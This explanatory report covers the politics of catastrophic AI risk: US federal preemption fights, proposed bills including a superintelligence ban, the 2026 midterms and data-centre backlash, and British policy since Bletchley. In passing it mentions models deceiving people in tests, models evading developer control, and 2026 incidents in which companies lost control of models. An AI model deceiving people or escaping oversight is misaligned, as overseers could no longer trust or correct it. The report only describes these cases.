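Congress has held few votes on AI, and the clearest was on federal preemption of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported Amodei's objection that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that the freeze could leave no regulator actively overseeing it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

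The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had led the push for the freeze but voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Opponents of the freeze also had different reasons. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, while many Republican governors objected to Washington overruling the states. Fear of catastrophe played some part. One politician quoted in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but in the same sentence complained about "destroying federalism". The vote showed that both parties disliked having no rules at all, which is a much weaker position than wanting rules against catastrophe.

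After an attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called a court fight over Colorado's law the test case.

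Only some of these state laws deal with catastrophe, so a politician can defend them for reasons unrelated to extinction. Colorado's 2024 law was about discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law explicitly covers models that evade their developer's control. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later that year.

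In June 2026 two members of the House tried to combine preemption of state AI laws with federal safety rules. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the California Republican Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because of Anthropic's announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that their 269-page Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

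House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft included a single national standard to appeal to Republicans and the audits to appeal to Democrats, but many Democrats thought the audits did not justify losing the state laws.

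Anthropic took a position between the two in the same month. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as its own proposal, which included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

By early December 2026, no federal law had overridden state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the varied state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become more likely.

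### Bills aimed at catastrophe

Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on AI for longer than any other prominent pair of senators from opposite parties. In September 2023 they proposed an independent body to license companies that develop the most advanced models. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control, and a company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. They also work on other harms from AI, and in October 2025 they introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

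*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had a narrower plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Several Democrats preferred to investigate first. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee with the power to compel testimony, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.

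The most drastic bill was *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 23 September by Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House. According to their summary, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

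The ban would cover much more than its name suggests. It applies to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and to systems that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI, and they use superintelligence for something well beyond it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted these words.

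Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people might act independently of human control (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He feared an event on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic. His interest in AI is also economic, and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. A week before releasing his bill to ban artificial superintelligence, he attended a conference on AI with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

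Despite this shared alarm, the bill had no Republican sponsor, and Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a "more measured approach", even though it had campaigned for a deal with China to "end the reckless competition".

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Law by December 2026? |
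|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal testing before release | No |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and freeze state laws for three years | No |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan (2026) | Thune (Republican), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks | No |
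| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | No |

All three bipartisan proposals would let companies keep building more capable models. The only proposal that would stop them has no main Republican sponsor. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress, because Trump could veto any bill. Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

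### The administration's case against slowing down

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Vice President J. D. Vance explained the administration's position to foreign governments in Paris the next month.

Trump's main argument since then has been the race with China. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Basu reported that Trump thought the warnings were about "things that won't happen". If he is right about both the value of winning and the warnings, slowing down would give up a great advantage without preventing any harm.

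The race argument holds only if the winner can control what it builds, which the people giving the warnings doubt. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it does not matter much who builds it first. Sanders therefore compared AI with nuclear weapons and pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their rivalry. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The nuclear comparison is useful only if each country can check the other's compliance, and software is easier to hide than missiles. Trump's position depends only partly on China, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would not want to slow down even if China agreed to.

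David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes an argument that depends less on China. He told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he dared the companies to slow themselves down and that he prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to a system of government approval.

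The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed that the companies could slow down without Congress. He rejected an emergency moratorium and warned against writing rules for something Congress did not yet understand. But he said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and asked for a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

The administration has been more cautious in practice than Trump's speeches suggest, and has restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. After the Chinese president's visit that month, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. LawAI called it a serious problem that officials were relying on legally questionable powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind", and wanted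 Congress to replace them with proper legislation. The administration seems willing to stop a particular model that worries its security officials, but not to slow AI development as a whole.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei had been asking for binding rules since before his September call for a slowdown. In June 2026 he wanted Trump to make testing mandatory for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he published an outline for legislation based on five principles:

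1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
5. The government would be able to control the pace of the most advanced AI.

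*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposal under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The delay would give evaluators time to find problems in a model before it helped build its successor, which might inherit them. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable given the rivalry with authoritarian states and the benefits the world would lose.

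Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed but thought the safety standards Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Under Amodei's proposal, Obernolte and other Republicans who want one national standard would lose their main reason to accept a federal safety law.

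Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the income of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% of the income of one that earns $50 million. Large companies can therefore gain from a costly rule even if they dislike paying for it.

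Whether this would happen depends on which companies the rules cover. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, and Congress could exempt small companies, as California did when it limited the strictest duties in SB 53 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks differently, saying that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove the safeguards. The two replies conflict, because exempting small developers would largely meet Sacks's objection but leave those models uncovered, and including them would impose the costs he describes.

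In response to Sacks's preference for liability, Amodei also said he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every regulation, but he does not think liability is enough. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of being sued is a weaker deterrent against the most serious risks.

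On Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. The company gave something up by doing this, but six weeks is a short delay, and a rival that was behind would have found it harder to accept.

Critics on the left shared some of Sacks's suspicion but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and saw this as a reason for governments to take power away from the companies. Casar likewise said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

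The companies' warnings do not seem to have won them much support in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

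### What national security professionals think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of current and former security officials, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 111 people answered between late April and mid-July 2026. They included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that nearly half had worked or were working in the Defense Department. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, was a partner in the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, funded it.

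Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Hostile use of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, is among the top three threats to national security | 72% |
| Best guess for the arrival of AGI (median) | 2032 |
| At least a 5% chance by 2050 that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people | 40% |
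| The chance of catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept to keep American leadership in AI | 61% |
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |

The 61% is the most striking result because it directly concerns Trump's main argument. The respondents had spent their careers working to keep America ahead of its rivals, and most of them thought the risk of catastrophe had reached or passed the limit of what they would accept to keep that lead. Only 40% put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more so, assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 21% of respondents put it below 5% and still thought it had reached their limit.

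The result on loss of control is harder to interpret. The institute wrote that 33% of the 111 respondents, or about 37 people, expected AI to operate beyond human control within 10 years, with no way to regain it. According to DiMolfetta's headline, however, dozens of officials saw "at least a 10% chance" that humans lose control. Both may describe the same answers. If so, "expected" is too strong, since someone who gives an event a 10% chance doesn't expect it to happen.

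The respondents were not a random sample of security officials. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it, and the survey's funder has a strong interest in the results. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute said it had found this group very difficult to reach. The survey closed before the summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models, which probably made the results less alarming.

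The high ranking of hostile use fits the journalist Klippenstein's (2026) account of the American intelligence agencies in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* He wrote that they see AI as magnifying existing threats and do not share the talk of an apocalypse. Both findings are compatible with the 40% who saw a real chance of 10 million deaths, because a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could kill that many people without anyone losing control of the AI.

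Respondents also feared regulatory capture, though for a different reason from Sacks. They thought the government had too few experts of its own to check what AI companies told it, and that companies could use this to shape policy for profit. Of the 42 who answered the section on cybersecurity, 93% wanted mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI. The institute noted that few national security professionals had called for such rules in public.

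## AI in the 2026 American midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger over data centres had helped Democrats, and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their money into victories.

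The election was the first good chance to see whether concern about AI affects how people vote. If it does, a fair number of voters should name AI as a reason for their choice, and candidates who campaign on AI should do better than similar candidates who do not.

### Two rival networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Federal law lets one person give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, so anyone who wants to spend millions supporting a candidate has to pay for separate advertising, usually through a super PAC.

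Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The network's stated mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

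The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, had received $20 million from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, so that it has allies in whichever party holds power.

The two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). Stan counts $79 million spent by all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. That total is well below the $125 million that Leading the Future alone had planned to spend, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The $79 million is also less than a fifth of what Elon Musk gave to political groups of all kinds.

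Most of the two networks' television and digital advertisements hardly mentioned AI. A super PAC needs its candidate to win, so it can advertise on whatever subject works best. The winner will probably remember who helped, and other politicians will notice. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs also changed their tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. Few voters can have known that AI was the reason for the advertisements, so the results of the candidates they supported are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

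Leading the Future did well in the spring party primaries. In March it backed three winners in safe Republican seats, including Jessica Steinmann in Texas, on whom it spent $500,000. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's strategists, said such successes had allowed it to expand, according to Fox News.

Success rates of this kind are easy to inflate by backing likely winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gave the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was therefore 91% (84 ÷ 92), but most of those wins came in races where the money made no difference.

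The most expensive fight between the two AI networks was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. According to Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally. In his victory speech, quoted in Fortune (2026), Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

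### Groups that did campaign on AI

Other groups wanted to make AI itself a reason to vote. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, ran advertisements in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. It criticised politicians of both parties. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

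In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win the primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat. The result is encouraging for Guardrails Alliance, but Davis might have won without its help, since he was the incumbent in such a good year for Democrats.

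### Five races

The candidates in the table disagreed about AI, or AI groups spent money on their race, or both.

| Race | Democrat (won) | Republican (lost) | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | Mike Rogers | El-Sayed proposed banning superintelligence |
| South Carolina, Senate | Annie Andrews | Darline Graham | Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election race |
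| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown | Jon Husted | Dispute over data centres and who pays for them |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel | Gabe Evans | Public First spent $600,000 against Evans |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Don Davis | Laurie Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout |

El-Sayed's victory in Michigan comes closest to a vote on catastrophic AI risk. He wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and he called AI the most important issue of the election. But he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and he attacked Rogers for benefiting from Musk's money. Any of these may have motivated his voters. Rogers had also lost the race for Michigan's other Senate seat in 2024, by less than half a percentage point, in a far better year for Republicans. Still, the race shows that a candidate can call for a ban on superintelligence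 and win a closely divided state.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll that helps explain why the proposal did no obvious harm to El-Sayed. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

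In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Graham, depending on the count. Andrews used the subject against Graham, the incumbent, in advertisements about "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), they portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about data centres than about people's living expenses. South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, so this is the race where AI, or AI money, most plausibly made a difference. Even so, the advertisements were about living expenses and influence, and the danger of losing control of AI played no visible part in them.

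Data centres were most prominent in Ohio. Brown told voters in an advertisement that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires", and named a huge data centre under construction in Wood County. Husted responded to the anger by sponsoring a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. They may have done so for other reasons, since Brown had lost Ohio's other Senate seat by less than four points in 2024, and also led among independents and among voters who thought the economy was bad.

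The safety side had its clearest success in Colorado, although Rutinel's record on AI has little to do with catastrophic risk. As a state legislator, Rutinel sponsored Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems.

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who ran for Congress in San Francisco, wrote SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, when he was a state senator. Curi listed him among the candidates who could make the AI safety movement more vocal in the next Congress. But the district is so heavily Democratic that the race could not show whether concern about AI moves voters from one party to the other.

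### What voters said had moved them

Surveys from the election seem to give very different results on how much AI mattered. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose post-election poll ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that, in exit polls, over half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor.

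| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, election week | Most important issue facing the country | Economy: about 40%; state of democracy: about 30% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | AI: 1%, the lowest of all options |
| Exit polls, November | Importance of AI data centres to the vote | A major factor for over half |

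Differences in the questions explain most of the disagreement between the surveys. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor in the exit poll, so it measured something closer to concern, while the other surveys measured salience. CBS News itself noted that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

The AP Voter Poll was by far the largest of these surveys. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), it covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and the economy and the state of democracy together accounted for about seven in ten answers. That left at most about three in ten for all other issues.

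Fear of catastrophe must have driven even fewer votes than AI as a whole. In The Argument's poll five months earlier, about a third of the voters who ranked AI among their top two issues thought that extinction from AI was likely. If the same proportion held for Cygnal's 1%, about one voter in 300 chose a candidate mainly because of AI and also thought extinction was likely. This estimate is rough because it combines two different polls and because rounding could have doubled the 1% figure.

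### Neither party owned the issue

An issue can move votes between parties only if voters think one party would handle it better. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 20% said Republicans were better on AI, 19% said Democrats, and 33% said neither. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found a small Republican lead on the question. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) called that lead the only good news for the party in the survey.

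Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (strongly in favour). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In most races, then, voters whose main worry was loss of control could not have relied on party labels to choose a candidate.

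On data centres, by contrast, voters came to prefer the Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a post-election Hart Research survey that gave Democrats a 21-point lead on the issue among voters in battleground districts. Climate Power, which published the result, said neither party had led in August. The group campaigns for clean energy and wants Democrats to keep talking about data centres, so its figure deserves some caution. The change is plausible, though, because Democrats had paid for $234 million of the $311 million in advertisements that mentioned AI data centres. Trump had written that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

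### Did a backlash decide races?

The best evidence for a backlash comes from local votes. Voters in 41 places decided on measures about data centres, and opponents of development won 40 times, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 proposals to help construction. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democratic and Republican areas had hardly differed. These votes were about data centres alone, so party loyalty could not hide people's views. Places where opponents had already organised were probably more likely to hold such a vote, but national polls also found broad opposition. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and just before the election EconoTimes reported another poll putting opposition at 72%. The autumn's advertising seems to have made an existing opinion more prominent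 without changing many minds.

It is much harder to show that the backlash changed who won seats. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) pointed to the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms tough on data centres. But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of data centres before the election. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

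Newsweek made a more systematic argument, reporting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were strong supporters of AI. This figure means little without the share of strong supporters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans favoured AI, most of the losers would have favoured it too, whatever made them lose.

Comparing Democratic candidates with one another is more useful because they all benefited from the same national mood. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) conceded that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, which supports data centres, nevertheless argued that the issue had hurt Republicans. It suggested that Democrats could not gain much by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Democrats in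 difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new subject. Either explanation could be true, but supporters of the backlash theory still lack the evidence they would most like to have, that campaigning on the issue won extra votes.

The national swing to the Democrats was large enough to account for most of the results. Most voters seemed exhausted by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The national result was a bit more than four points better for Democrats than public polling had suggested (Yglesias, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, 2026). *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that recruits Democratic candidates, counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by 10 points. Kansas elected its first Democratic senator since before the Second World War,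 in a race on which AI groups spent only $81,000. Democrats could easily have won Michigan and Ohio because of the same swing, without any help from AI.

This also weakens both camps' claims about the effect of the money. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and Public First itself had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on Rhett Marques, who then lost to a Democrat. By White's count, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to produce a result, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio. AI groups spent about $7 million in the races White lists as defeats. In October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

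### Bills, jobs, billionaires and catastrophe

Most of the reasons people gave for disliking data centres concerned their own lives or communities. According to Climate Power's account of the Hart Research survey, voters blamed AI data centres for higher energy costs more than they blamed anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump. Others worried about water. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some suspected that companies would use them for surveillance.

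Jobs were a separate worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, met young union members who feared that AI would take away the careers they had just begun. He thought voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. The people he described were afraid for their place in the economy, although his words sound a little like the fear of losing control of AI.

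Dislike of billionaires probably mattered too. Musk gave more than $400 million, more than any other donor. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that the candidate Musk backed in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. But voters had not simply turned against the rich, since a proposed wealth tax in California was behind in the count.

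Worries about data centres are hard to separate completely from fear of AI. Persily thought that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, which may be the only part of the AI industry that a town can vote against. People who expect a catastrophe and those who resent their electricity bills can both support a ban on new data centres, which would slow AI development if enough places adopted it.

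Climate Power urged the new Democratic majority to make technology companies pay for their own electricity and grid connections, run new data centres on clean energy, and give communities a say over projects. At least 14 Democratic governors had already acted or proposed rules on power and costs. Such rules could satisfy many of the voters who were angry about data centres, but they would not restrict which AI models companies could train.

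## British governments from the Bletchley summit to the warnings of late 2026

Senior British politicians took up catastrophic AI risk earlier than their counterparts in Washington, and voters played little part in this. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The same three executives signed the statement on extinction six days later, and in early June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety.

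Only that March, his government had published a policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new law or regulator. Several things probably moved Sunak to do more. He had been interested in technology since his time at Stanford. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain, having left the European Union, was looking for issues on which it could bring countries together. Hosting a summit also let a prime minister whose party was about 20 points behind in the polls look like a statesman. None of this shows that his worry was insincere. He put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had just written an essay asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

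In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he told people not to lose sleep over it yet. He also refused to rush to regulate, because he doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws about something the government did not understand, and he wanted the state to learn about it first. Almost everyone then testing the most capable models for dangers worked for the companies that built them, and Sunak did not want the companies "marking their own homework".

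### The Bletchley Declaration and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. They agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but also mentioned problems of control, in which a model does not do what people want. The declaration therefore covers both people misusing AI and AI acting on its own, though it does not use the word "extinction".

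China's signature was the summit's main diplomatic success, since many people had doubted that Beijing and Washington would sign the same text on AI. The signature was easier to get because the text required countries only to cooperate on research and meet again, and left each free to classify and regulate the risks in its own way. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

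Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute to do this testing for Britain. It grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, hired researchers from the AI companies, and examined whether models could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether they could escape human control. But it had no legal power to demand access to a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release. Sunak's government had conceded two months earlier that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once the risks were better understood.

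### Labour's promise and the turn to growth

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, committed it only to seeking to establish "the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers.

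The government did not introduce the bill. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Most of them concerned data centres, computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services. Starmer needed economic growth to pay for those services, and strict rules might have led AI companies to invest elsewhere. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, which disliked AI regulation.

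On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its work changed less than its name suggested, because bias had never been its main subject and its researchers continued to study how people might lose control of AI. That summer it started a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. But the new name showed Washington and the companies that the government no longer wanted to talk about AI mainly as a danger. An international network of such institutes, founded in 2024, later dropped "Safety" from its name too.

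By mid-2026, Britain had one of the world's best teams for studying catastrophic AI risk but no law based on its findings.

### The return of the issue in 2026

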